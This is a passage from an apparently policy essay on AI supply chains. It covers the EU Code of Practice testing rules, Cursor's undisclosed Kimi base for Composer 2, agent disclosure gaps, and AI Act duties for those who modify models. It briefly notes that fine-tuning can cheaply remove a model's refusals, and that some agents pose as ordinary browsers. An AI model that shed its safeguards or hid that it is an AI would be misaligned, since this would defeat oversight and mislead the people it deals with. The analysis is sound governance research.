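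Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, in places such as email scanners. Hosts can also review an account's whole history, which reveals more about intent than a single request. Narayanan and Kapoor would still use tests, chiefly as early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, and would have outsiders lead them. A developer has a reason not to search thoroughly, because building a powerful attack tool around its own model may reveal a danger it can't fix.

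The essay allows exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to produce because they are harmful whatever anyone does with them. It also says its argument applies less strongly to accidents than to misuse. That seems right for a system like Larch, where the model receives the code, the ticket and the test results and so has much of the context it needs to avoid a mistake. But an attacker can choose what to leave out. Jones and colleagues' results support the essay on misuse, since the frontier model contributed to harm without receiving a malicious request.

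Cullen (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replies that some protections belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket rules either way are unhelpful. Rare technical knowledge is probably the best case for this reply. If a model never learns some scarce detail of how to make a weapon, builders can't expose it by accident and users can't extract it with a clever request. This protection is also present in every product built on the model, whereas each builder has to install and maintain its own filter.

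Narayanan and Kapoor argue that information about biological weapons is already on the internet, and that the hard steps are obtaining materials and working in a laboratory. They add that most questions an attacker would ask are about general biology. Whether this defeats the case for removing such information from a model depends partly on how easy the information is to find elsewhere. Removing a widely published fact achieves little if the scaffold includes a search tool, but removing something hard to find could achieve a good deal, unless the model is capable enough to work it out or someone restores it by fine-tuning. In either case, legitimate researchers may lose something useful.

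The slogan is right about most everyday misuse, but it goes too far. Developers have good reason to keep a narrow class of scarce and very dangerous knowledge out of their models, but much less reason to expect a model to recognise a phishing email. A test in which a model refuses obvious requests for phishing emails is weak evidence of how many it will help to write.

### How the EU's Code of Practice responds

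EU law regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems that contain them, so the gap between the two is a practical problem for regulators. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts, is meant to narrow this gap. It gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories. It lists xAI as having signed only the safety and security chapter, and does not list Meta.

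The safety chapter covers only models that pose systemic risk. Its chairs assumed this would mean about 5 to 15 developers, according to their statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules began on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules took effect, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

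The code's testing rules address weak elicitation. Developers must test a model with the same level of skill as the people likely to misuse it, and with scaffolds and tools equivalent to those in its expected use. Expected use includes products the developers plan themselves and products they know of that already use similar models. A developer that expects customers to build coding assistants should therefore test its model with the ability to edit files and run programs. Testers should also have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and the code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests.

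Because even a good test can miss something, the code also requires a safety margin when a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for later improvements in ability, tests that understated what the model can do, and safeguards that fail. Suppose a developer would withhold a model that could complete a 20-hour attack, and its tests show success only on 4-hour tasks. The margin should reflect the chance that a better scaffold or a larger budget would let the model complete the longer attack. The code gives no formula for the margin, and any single number would be hard to defend because gains after training vary so much from task to task. The drawback is that each developer largely sets its own margin.

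The third requirement is to keep testing. Developers run lighter tests at points they define in advance, for example when inference budgets grow or users gain new kinds of access. They must update their full assessment when they have reason to think it no longer holds. The code's examples include further training, additional tools, more inference compute and a material change in how other systems use the model. Developers that make the change themselves must finish the new assessment before release. They must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as for models whose abilities and behaviour haven't changed.

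Some developers were doing part of this in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the code's rule with the practices of eight companies. It records flexible token limits in hacking tests and repeated attempts in weapons-related tests. These practices help with the budget problem, but they don't show how a model behaves inside someone else's product.

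### What a developer still cannot foresee

Under the code, a developer should consider other software around its model "as reasonably foreseeable", and must document how systems use the model only "insofar as the Signatory is aware" of it. These qualifications are fair, since no company can test a product it has never heard of. But they also mean that the duty to reassess may never arise for a change that stays private. The developer of Larch's model can foresee coding assistants with access to bug reports, but not that a skill's author will make a script skip slow tests in the same month that the builder shortens the approval screen.

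The developer also can't test its model alongside one that another company will release next year. The code lists interactions with other AI models among the sources of risk developers should consider, and an attacker's likely skills could well include combining models, but the code doesn't expressly require tests of such combinations. Monitoring after release can fill some of the gap. The code suggests collecting user feedback, offering rewards for reported flaws and watching public forums and software repositories, though these methods are more likely to find a popular attack tool than an error in Merrow's payroll.

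Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act assumes systems with clear boundaries at release, fairly stable risks and well-defined roles, and that agents strain all of these assumptions. An agent may choose its tools while it works. If Larch's scaffold let the model find and connect to a new tool server during a job, the system that edited the payroll code would not have existed until after Dana typed the instruction, so neither the model developer nor the builder could have tested it beforehand.

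## What goes undisclosed, and who needs to know it?

Testers can only examine the parts of a system they know about. Companies that sell AI products often don't name the model inside, the firms that altered it or the tests anyone ran on the result. In 2026 a popular coding tool became the best-known example.

### A coding model with an unnamed base

On 19 March 2026, Anysphere, which makes the coding assistant Cursor and is usually called Cursor itself, launched a model called Composer 2. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* credits the model's improvement to the company's "first continued pretraining run", which means further training of an existing model on a large amount of new text. The post didn't say whose model Cursor had started with.

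A developer known as Fynn found out within hours, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that records what an application sends over the internet, and found the model identifier `kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast` in one request. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and "rl" is the usual abbreviation for reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot's employees with the discovery instead. Fynn's claim looks stronger because a customer who raised the matter in Cursor's forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!* linked to Fynn's post.

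Cursor confirmed within hours that it had built Composer 2 on a Kimi base. Lee Robinson, a vice president, said that about a quarter of the compute behind the model had gone into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Cursor's share was large enough to raise the question of whether it had legally become a model developer. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base" and promised to fix that for the next model, The Decoder reported.

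The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), also from March, names Kimi K2.5 and says Cursor chose it for its efficiency and its results on internal coding tests. Rush thanks the Kimi team in *A technical report on Composer 2*, a post on Cursor's site. The launch post still didn't mention Kimi in April. When the next model came out in May, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* named the base model from the start.

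The omission may also have breached Moonshot's licence. Anyone can use Kimi K2.5 commercially, but a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must "prominently display" the model's name in its interface. Cursor's annualised revenue was $2 billion in February 2026, or about $167 million a month, according to *Cursor Ships Composer 2*, so the clause appears to have applied.

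Cursor had a separate arrangement, however. In a public statement copied on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, a model-hosting company, under an "authorized commercial partnership". That agreement may have waived the display requirement, but its terms aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether Cursor broke any promise to Moonshot.

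Even a clear breach would have given Cursor's customers little help. The clause protects Moonshot, which can choose whether to enforce it, and it doesn't apply to products below both thresholds. The licence for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, goes further by requiring companies that sell access to models to have a separate agreement with Moonshot once their revenue passes $20 million in a year (Willison, 2026). This gives Moonshot more control over hosts, but a product's users may learn nothing from a private agreement.

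A bank with a rule against Chinese models could not have applied it to Composer 2 on launch day. Two committees of the US House of Representatives then took up the issue in April, opening an investigation into Anysphere and the holiday-rental company Airbnb (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). In a 50-page report in November, they cautioned American firms against Chinese open-weight models and warned that removing them later could take years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). Cursor may now drop such models (Constantin, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*, 2026).

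A model's country of origin is not evidence of a defect. Fireworks runs Kimi on its own platform, so customers' code need not reach Moonshot. A buyer therefore needs to know where a model runs as well as its name. The name also matters to a security team, which could use it to check Composer 2 for weaknesses already found in Kimi.

Fynn's discovery depended on an oversight by Cursor, which had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model but not, at first, for Composer 2. Cursor soon blocked it there too, so the next unnamed base model may be harder to identify. Identifying the base still leaves much unknown. Moonshot published Kimi K2.5's weights but not its training code, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5*.

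### What 30 agent developers publish

The 2025 AI Agent Index gives a more systematic picture. Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates and kept 30 widely used, general-purpose agents that were publicly available by the end of 2025. Their criteria exclude coding-only products such as GitHub Copilot, and would exclude Larch too. For each agent they filled in 45 fields, such as its model, approval settings and safety tests, for a total of 1,350.

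Seven of the researchers annotated the 30 agents. Each handled the same categories of fields for every agent, so that one person judged each question throughout. A second researcher reviewed every entry, and the team settled 37 disagreements by discussion. They relied on public documents and comments from the companies, and did not run their own tests. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% replied, and only four offered substantive comments.

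The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Most of the gaps were in safety, evaluation and social impact, where 135 of the 240 fields were empty, compared with about 8% of all the others. Agents for business workflows had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety fields empty, against 44% for chat products. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Moonshot and Manus each had information in just one.

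| What the researchers could find | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A reward scheme or other channel for reporting security flaws | 18 |
| Scores on tests of ability | 9 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Safety testing by an outside party | 3 |

A system card is a developer's description of a system's tests and known risks. Four of the 30 agents had their own cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that train their own models. The other 26 had at most a card for the underlying model, which covers neither the agent's tools nor its permissions.

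Nearly all the agents run on three model families. If the three companies behind those families published better documentation, buyers would know more about the model in almost every product, but not about the rest of the product. Nine agents let customers choose among models from different suppliers, and a customer who switches may end up with a combination of model and scaffold for which nobody has published a safety test.

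Few of the agents identify themselves to the people and websites they deal with. For 21 of the 30, the researchers found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. Seven publish stable labels and network addresses that a website can check. Six send labels like those of an ordinary Chrome browser, so their visits look like a person's. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically.

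These figures cover only public information. The index uses "None found" when a search turned up nothing and "None" only when the researchers confirmed that nothing existed. A company marked "None found" may have tested its agent thoroughly and kept the results private, or published them in a language other than English or Mandarin, the two the researchers covered. The counts are therefore weak evidence of how safe the agents are, but good evidence of what a buyer could have learned at the end of 2025. HubSpot, for example, disclosed that an outside firm had tried to break into its agent product, but not how the firm did it or what it found. A buyer can learn little from that unless HubSpot shares the results privately.

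### Explanations that pass from firm to firm

Companies can share what they know and still mislead the people at the end of the supply chain. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *AI Supply Chains*, using a hiring tool as an example. One company's software reads text from an image of a CV, a second company's software picks out the relevant facts, and a third company's software estimates the candidate's quality. The employer's own tool then recommends whom to hire. The employer has to explain each decision but can't look inside the other companies' models.

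The study uses a common kind of explanation, an estimate of how much a model's output would change if one input changed slightly. Each company supplies this estimate for its own model, and the employer combines the estimates using the chain rule from calculus, which in the simplest case means multiplying them.

Suppose an extra year of experience really adds 0.5 to a supplier's quality score, and each point of quality adds 2 to the employer's hiring score. An extra year then adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the hiring score. If the supplier reports 0.6 and the employer estimates 2.2 for its own tool, the explanation gives 0.6 × 2.2 = 1.32. The supplier's figure is 20% too high and the employer's is 10% too high, but the result is 32% too high.

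Hopkins and colleagues proved a general version of this for a chain of *d* models. The expected squared error of the final explanation is at most

*C*^(*d*−1) × *E* + *K* × (1 + *C* + … + *C*^(*d*−2)).

*E* is the expected squared error in the explanation of the model furthest upstream, and *C* and *K* are constants that depend on the models and on how noisy the companies' estimates are. If *C* is 2, the first term doubles with every added company, reaching 16 times *E* in a chain of five. The formula gives an upper limit rather than a forecast, and the limit grows this way only when *C* is greater than 1. The proof assumes that the companies' errors are random and independent.

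The researchers then ran simulations with small neural networks and artificial data, comparing the combined explanation with one from someone who could query the whole chain directly. The two explanations pointed in increasingly different directions as the chain grew longer and as each model drew on more suppliers. The researchers also measured how much a rejected applicant following each explanation would have to change to reverse the decision. Following the combined explanation consistently required more change, so a real applicant might spend a year on the wrong qualification.

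None of these networks was a real product, and Larch writes code rather than scoring people, so the numbers don't carry over. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that companies should take care when passing any kind of information along a chain, which is plausible, though the proof covers only one kind of explanation. The same study gives a second reason not to rely on a supplier's documents, which is that a description of the original model may be wrong about the modified one. In a simplified mathematical model of fine-tuning, a modifier could undo a fairness property the original developer had built in, and doing so made it harder to meet the modifier's own goals.

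The direct remedy is to let the last company query the whole chain. One explanation can take hundreds or thousands of queries, which would be too many for every decision but reasonable for a disputed one. For example, an investigator looking into the underpayment at Merrow would learn more from rerunning ticket 418 many times with small changes than from five suppliers' separate accounts, provided the host still offered the same model version.

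### Who needs which facts

Publishing everything to everyone would bury the useful facts. The table sets out what different people would need to know about Larch.

| Who | What they need to know | What they would use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | The model's limits, licence and retirement date; what the consultancy changed | Choosing a model and deciding what to retest |
| Deployer (Merrow) | The base model; who runs each part, and where; tests of the whole product | Deciding what Larch may do without approval |
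| Affected person (a night worker) | That an AI system changed the payroll program; how the error arose; who will correct it | Getting the missing pay |
| Regulator | Full test methods and results; reports of incidents; every supplier's name | Deciding whom to investigate and what to stop |
| Security researcher | Versions and connections; permission to test; an address for reports | Finding flaws before an attacker does |

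The night worker is in the weakest position. The worker probably has a contract only with the employer, not with Merrow, the consultancy or the skill's author. The AI Act gives people a right to have the deployer explain certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems. But the deployer is at the end of the chain, where Hopkins and colleagues found the explanations least reliable. A coding assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk anyway, even when it edits payroll software.

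The builder is better placed, because it pays its suppliers and can demand documents as a condition of buying. It may still know nothing about its suppliers' suppliers. Hopkins and colleagues call the result a hidden interaction. If the same faulty examples went into both the consultancy's fine-tuning and the skill that writes Larch's tests, the tests could miss the model's mistakes. The builder would then wrongly take a passed test as independent confirmation.

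### What EU law makes model developers tell builders

Article 53 of the AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to provide, and keep up to date, information for builders who intend to put the model into their own products. The information must let a builder understand what the model can and can't do and meet its own duties under the Act.

An annex sets the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, release date, licence, architecture and number of parameters. The developer must also describe the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the tools or instructions a builder needs to connect the model to other software and, where applicable, the type and origin of the training data. Developers that signed the transparency chapter of the EU's Code of Practice have agreed to answer builders' requests for further information within 14 days,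 except in unusual circumstances.

The EU's AI Office can request a fuller file that covers the training method, compute and energy use. For models with systemic risk, the file also includes test results, which are not part of the minimum information builders must receive. Larch's builder might therefore learn how many parameters the model has but not how well it did on hacking tasks, although the hacking results would be more useful for deciding which tools to connect.

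Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to give builders this document unless the model poses systemic risk. Builders can examine such a model's weights, but these are a poor substitute for a page describing its known failures. The developers of the ticket server and the skill have no obligations under Article 53, because they don't supply a general-purpose model.

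The duty also requires only that the model developer inform the builder. Article 53 would not have revealed which model was inside Composer 2, because Moonshot would have given the information to Cursor, which already knew. The article does not require a company like Cursor, acting purely as a builder, to tell its customers the model's name. For most ordinary products, customers who want the name have to ask for it in the contract.

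### A bill of materials for Larch

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's parts, their versions and their suppliers. Software companies already exchange these lists, often in the CycloneDX or SPDX format, and both formats now have fields for AI models. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of many software products to keep a bill of materials, but not to publish it. A short bill of materials for Larch, as Merrow uses it, might contain the following.

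| Part | Version | Supplier | Made from | Runs on | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold and system prompt | 4.2.0 | Builder | Own code | Merrow's laptops | 9f3a… |
| Payroll model | 3 | Consultancy | General model, May 2026 | Host's machines | None |
| General model | May 2026 | Model developer | Not stated | Host's machines | None |
| Test-writing skill | 1.9 | Skill's author | Own code | Merrow's laptops | c41e… |
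| Ticket server | 2.7, according to its author | Server's author | Not stated | Author's computers | None |

In the actual file, each row would be an entry with named fields that a program can search. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one character of the skill's script changes its fingerprint, so Merrow can check that every laptop has the version on the list. Merrow can't do this for the models or the ticket server because it has no copy of their files.

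The list is most useful when someone reports a flaw. If a researcher finds that version 1.9 of the skill exposes passwords, Merrow can search all its software bills and find every affected product in minutes. Bills from different dates also help after an accident. Someone investigating the underpaid wages could see that Merrow had moved from version 1.8 to 1.9 of the skill shortly before the faulty edit. The investigator wouldn't learn from the bill that 1.9 skips slow tests, but would know which script to read.

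The bill's biggest weakness is remote parts. It stays the same if the ticket server's author rewrites the code but still reports version 2.7, or if the host swaps the model but keeps its name. The bill also leaves out Merrow's permissions and Larch's saved memory. It could record the permissions, but an entry for memory would be out of date after the next session.

A bill also depends on what each supplier is willing to disclose. In March 2026 Cursor could have issued one that listed Composer 2 under its own name and left "made from" blank. A customer can see a blank and refuse to buy until the supplier fills it in. A false entry is harder to catch, but it gives the customer a claim against the supplier if the contract covers the bill's accuracy.

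### Trade secrets and attackers

Companies can reasonably withhold information that competitors could copy or attackers could use, but neither concern is very persuasive for the name of a base model. Cursor published the name along with a long account of its training methods, and two months later it launched another model on the same base. VentureBeat and The Decoder suspect that Cursor had kept quiet because it wanted to appear to build its own models. VentureBeat adds that Kimi's Chinese origin was awkward. Both explanations are guesses, but neither motive would make the name a trade secret.

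The case for secrecy is much stronger for training data. The consultancy's collection of repaired payroll programs is probably its most valuable asset, and some of the files may contain details of real employees. Merrow needs to know which kinds of payroll the files cover, but it doesn't need to see them. If the consultancy had disclosed in one sentence that they included hardly any shifts across midnight, that would have helped Merrow more than the files themselves.

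A public list of exact versions can help attackers, who can match it against known flaws, but keeping it secret mainly keeps customers uninformed. Fynn identified Composer 2's base within hours using a common debugging tool, which a competent attacker could also have done but most customers would never have tried. Publishing the details of an unfixed flaw, or the exact rules of a filter that blocks harmful requests, is riskier because it gives attackers information that may be hard to discover independently. Staufer and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem, since their list of poorly documented agents could point attackers towards easy targets. They published it because everything in it was already public.

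A sensible division would make public the names of the base model and the company that runs it, and an address for reporting flaws. Every paying customer would get the bill of materials and the results of tests on the whole product. Details of unfixed flaws and full test methods would go to regulators and to researchers who agree to keep them confidential until a fix is ready. Customers should get their access as a standard contract term, because a firm of Merrow's size may lack the bargaining power to negotiate it. The night workers would still depend on their employer to ask Merrow what went wrong, and on Merrow to have kept the records.

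## When does a party that modifies a system take on a developer's duties?

Larch's consultancy changed the model's weights, the builder wrote the scaffold and Merrow added tools. The EU's AI Act treats these changes differently because it has one set of rules for models and another for systems. A company that alters a model usually takes on a model developer's duties only if it does a very large amount of further training. A company that puts a system to a sensitive new use can take on the system developer's duties even if it changes no code.

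### The roles in the AI Act

Under the Act, a "provider" is a party that develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name. The company that trained Larch's model is a model provider, Larch's builder is a system provider, and Merrow is the deployer. *General-purpose AI models*, an overview by the law firm CMS, points out that the model provider and the system provider can be different companies, each with its own obligations. Anthropic has both roles for Claude Code.

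Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Most must also document the model for regulators and those who build on it. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also test it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Most duties of system providers and deployers apply only when a system is "high-risk". That category covers both safety components of certain regulated products and uses in areas such as hiring, education and policing.

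A company can become a model provider without modifying anything. If a developer outside the EU clearly rules out any use of its model there, and another company puts the model into a product it sells in the EU anyway, the European Commission treats that second company as the model's provider. The second company would then have to document training it had no part in.

### A third of the original compute

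The EU AI Act doesn't settle who is responsible for a modified general-purpose model, as the law firm Orrick explains in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

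The threshold is relative because training compute is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of training data. The same data takes more compute on a larger model, so small changes to large models would exceed a fixed threshold. In practice, the test roughly compares amounts of data. If the developer trained Larch's model on 15 trillion tokens, the consultancy would have to train it on more than 5 trillion to cross the threshold. Its repaired payroll programs might come to 10 million tokens, or one 500,000th of that.

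A modifier that can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a fallback threshold. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. The table applies both rules to two hypothetical models.

| Original model | Its training compute | Threshold if the modifier knows this | Fallback threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
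| Without systemic risk | 3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | About 3.3 × 10²² |
| With systemic risk | 3 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

In both rows, the threshold is 30 times lower for a modifier that doesn't know the original figure. This gives modifiers a reason to ask for the figure or estimate it, and the guidelines allow estimates with an error of up to 30%. A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore expose its customers to duties they would otherwise avoid.

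A modifier that passes the threshold needs technical documents covering only its modification, not the whole model. Its copyright policy and public summary need to cover only the data it used. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative in the EU. Modifiers that release their version under a free and open-source licence can skip the technical documents and the representative, unless the model poses systemic risk. The Commission doesn't count a licence as free and open-source if it requires large users to get separate permission, so terms like those of Moonshot's Kimi K3 would not qualify.

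The duties are much heavier if the original model poses systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the requirements for testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and security. The Commission's reason is that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how so much further training will change the risk.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's publication page for the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) showed no revision as of May 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law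 firm's summary from July, gives 2026 dates for the guidelines but describes the same 10²³ threshold for general-purpose models.

### Was Cursor the provider of Composer 2?

Composer 2, the coding model that Cursor built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, is a rare example of a modification large enough to meet the criterion. According to Cursor, about a quarter of the total compute went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. On those figures, Cursor used about three times the original compute, or about nine times the threshold.

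Some of Cursor's compute may not count toward the threshold, because for models without systemic risk the guidelines include only compute that contributes directly to updating the weights. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute to generate trial answers, and lawyers could argue about whether that compute contributes directly. But Cursor would still exceed the threshold even if only an eighth of its compute counted.

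Several other conditions must hold before Cursor has a model provider's duties. One is that Composer 2 must itself be a general-purpose model. The usual signs are training that used more than 10²³ operations and the ability to generate language, which the Commission takes to include code. The guidelines exclude models that do only a narrow set of tasks well, such as playing chess or transcribing speech. Cursor seems to have a weak case for this exclusion, because Composer 2 follows instructions in ordinary language and works on many kinds of software.

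Cursor must also have made the model available in the EU as part of a business. Selling the app to a programmer in Berlin would be enough. Finally, it must have trained the model for itself and not on Moonshot's behalf. Cursor fairly clearly did, but the answer is less clear for Larch's consultancy, which ordered its fine-tuning through an API and never had the weights. The guidelines suggest that control over the weights may determine who counts as having made the modification.

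If Cursor is the provider, it may also have the duties that come with systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and a developer that starts from existing weights must include the compute used to train them. Moonshot reports that Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on about 30 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter for each token, its training took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Composer 2's total is about four times that, or roughly 2.4 × 10²⁵, which would put it above the threshold.

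On this rough estimate, Composer 2 took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Cursor would have had to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model would pass the threshold. It could have argued in the same notification that Composer 2 didn't match the most advanced models and so posed no systemic risk.

Provider status would also have required Cursor to tell the public that Composer 2 is a modified version of Kimi, which its launch post left out. The Commission's template for the public summary of training content has a field for any earlier model that the new one modifies.

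### Changes that the compute test misses

Larch's builder can never meet the criterion by improving its scaffold, because a scaffold uses no training compute. Whether a calculation counts can depend on how its results are used. Suppose a company has a model write 100 solutions to a problem and then trains the model on the best ten. The company must include the compute for all 100 when it checks whether its model has passed the systemic-risk threshold. If a scaffold instead generates 100 solutions and gives the user the best one, none of that compute counts. Yet in Davidson and colleagues' survey, choosing among 100 answers improved results on maths problems by the same amount as a 26-fold increase in training compute would have.

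The criterion also misses small amounts of training with large effects. Someone who fine-tunes a model to stop refusing harmful requests may need only a tiny fraction of the original compute. The guidelines could still cover this person, because the test is whether systemic risk has changed significantly, and compute is only an indicator. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A modifier accused of making a small but dangerous change could cite that answer in its defence.

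The Commission gives no measurements to justify a threshold of a third rather than a tenth or a half. It expects training on this scale to change a model significantly, and it accepts that few current modifications reach the threshold. The best argument for the test is that most hobbyists can see at once that they are far below the threshold. If the test measured abilities instead, thousands of small modifiers would have to run benchmarks to learn that they had no duties.

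The guidelines also lack a rule for adding up successive changes. Suppose a consultancy trains a model four times in a year, each time using a tenth of the original compute. No single round passes the one-third threshold, but together they come to 40%. The guidelines treat all of a provider's later work on its own model as part of the same model, which might suggest adding the rounds together. But the consultancy isn't a provider unless it passes the threshold, so that rule may not apply to it.

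The calculation is harder when several companies modify a model in turn. One company might add 20% and sell the result to another, which adds a further 20%. A regulator would have to decide whether to combine the two, and whether the second company's "original model" is the first developer's or the version it bought. If each company counts only its own work, a firm could split a large modification between two subsidiaries, but if the last company must count everything, it becomes responsible for training it had no control over. A sensible rule would combine the changes made by a company and its affiliates but exclude those made by unrelated suppliers.

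### When a new use makes a system high-risk

Training compute plays no part in the rules for systems, which depend mainly on how people will use them. Article 25 of the Act covers changes of responsibility, and the European Commission's *Article 25* gives the current text. A distributor, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of these cases:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
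- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Suppose Merrow starts using Larch to evaluate its programmers' work and recommend whom to dismiss. The builder sold Larch as a coding assistant, but evaluating workers is one of the Act's high-risk uses. Merrow would become the provider of a high-risk system, even if it had only written a new instruction. It would have to manage the system's risks, prepare technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment, the formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

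The builder would no longer be the provider of that particular system, but it would have to help Merrow comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended Article 25 in July 2026 to spell out what this help includes. The builder must supply adequate technical documentation, disclose the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and give Merrow access for testing. It has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

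These rules don't apply yet. The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 25, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

Even then, the rules will generally not cover a type of system that was on the market before the relevant date until its design changes significantly. This exemption makes sense for a machine that leaves the factory finished, but the builder of a product like Larch may release an update every week, and someone will have to decide which update changes the design significantly.

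"Substantial modification" raises a similar problem. The Act defines it as a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A provider can therefore keep many updates outside the definition by planning for them in that assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues that companies must anticipate which changes will trigger new duties, since AI systems change so often. The EU's AI Office was still preparing guidance on the subject in June 2026.

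### General-purpose systems and the builder's disclaimer

A system's intended purpose depends heavily on how its provider describes it. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in May 2026. Under the draft, according to the law firm Mayer Brown, a system would be high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't exclude high-risk uses. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) concludes from more than 130 pages of examples that the Commission intends to apply the high-risk rules broadly.

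The draft gives builders of general-purpose assistants a strong reason to exclude high-risk uses. A clear exclusion can keep a product out of the high-risk category, and a builder that also forbids customers from making the product high-risk can avoid the duty to help anyone who does. The exclusion has to be consistent with the product's instructions, advertising and technical documents, because these also help determine its intended purpose. For example, a builder that advertises its product for hiring could hardly rely on an exclusion in its terms of use.

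This division of duties is fair to a builder whose customer knowingly breaks the terms. But the customer then has to document and assess a system that it didn't build, and Article 25 gives it no right to the builder's help. The programmers whom Merrow evaluates would depend on the company that knows least about how Larch works. Lawmakers could narrow the exemption so that a builder still had to disclose known failures, which would take little extra work because the builder has already found them.

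The draft isn't binding and may change. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

### Tool makers outside both roles

Larch's ticket server is ordinary software that reads and updates a database, so it is neither a general-purpose model nor an AI system. Its author is therefore neither a model provider nor a system provider under the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues identify this gap. They also think that duties that rely on providers to disclose information don't adequately address the wider many-hands problem, in which responsibility is spread across many parties.

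Article 25 closes part of the gap for high-risk systems by requiring the provider and the supplier of any model, tool, service or component to agree in writing on the information, access and help the provider needs. This rule doesn't apply to suppliers that make their tools publicly available under a free and open-source licence. Regardless of the licence, it wouldn't apply to Larch's ticket server as long as Larch itself isn't high-risk.

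Written agreements also work best when the system's provider chooses its suppliers. Merrow's administrator picked the ticket server from a marketplace after buying Larch, so Larch's builder may never have heard of the server's author. If a scaffold lets the model connect to new tool servers during a job, nobody has time to negotiate a contract before the tool runs.

A good reason to exempt open-source authors is that they can't reasonably negotiate with every company that copies a short script they gave away, and many would stop publishing if they had to. It would be more practical to make the company that connects a tool to a high-risk system responsible for checking the tool, since that company at least knows what the system does and what access the tool will have.

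Supervision is also split. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office alone supervises most AI systems built by the same company or corporate group as their underlying model, and national authorities supervise most others. The AI Office would therefore oversee the developer of Larch's model, while a national authority would oversee Larch's builder. If Cursor's training made it the provider of Composer 2, the AI Office would probably supervise both the model and the coding assistant that Cursor built around it.

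### American laws that select large developers

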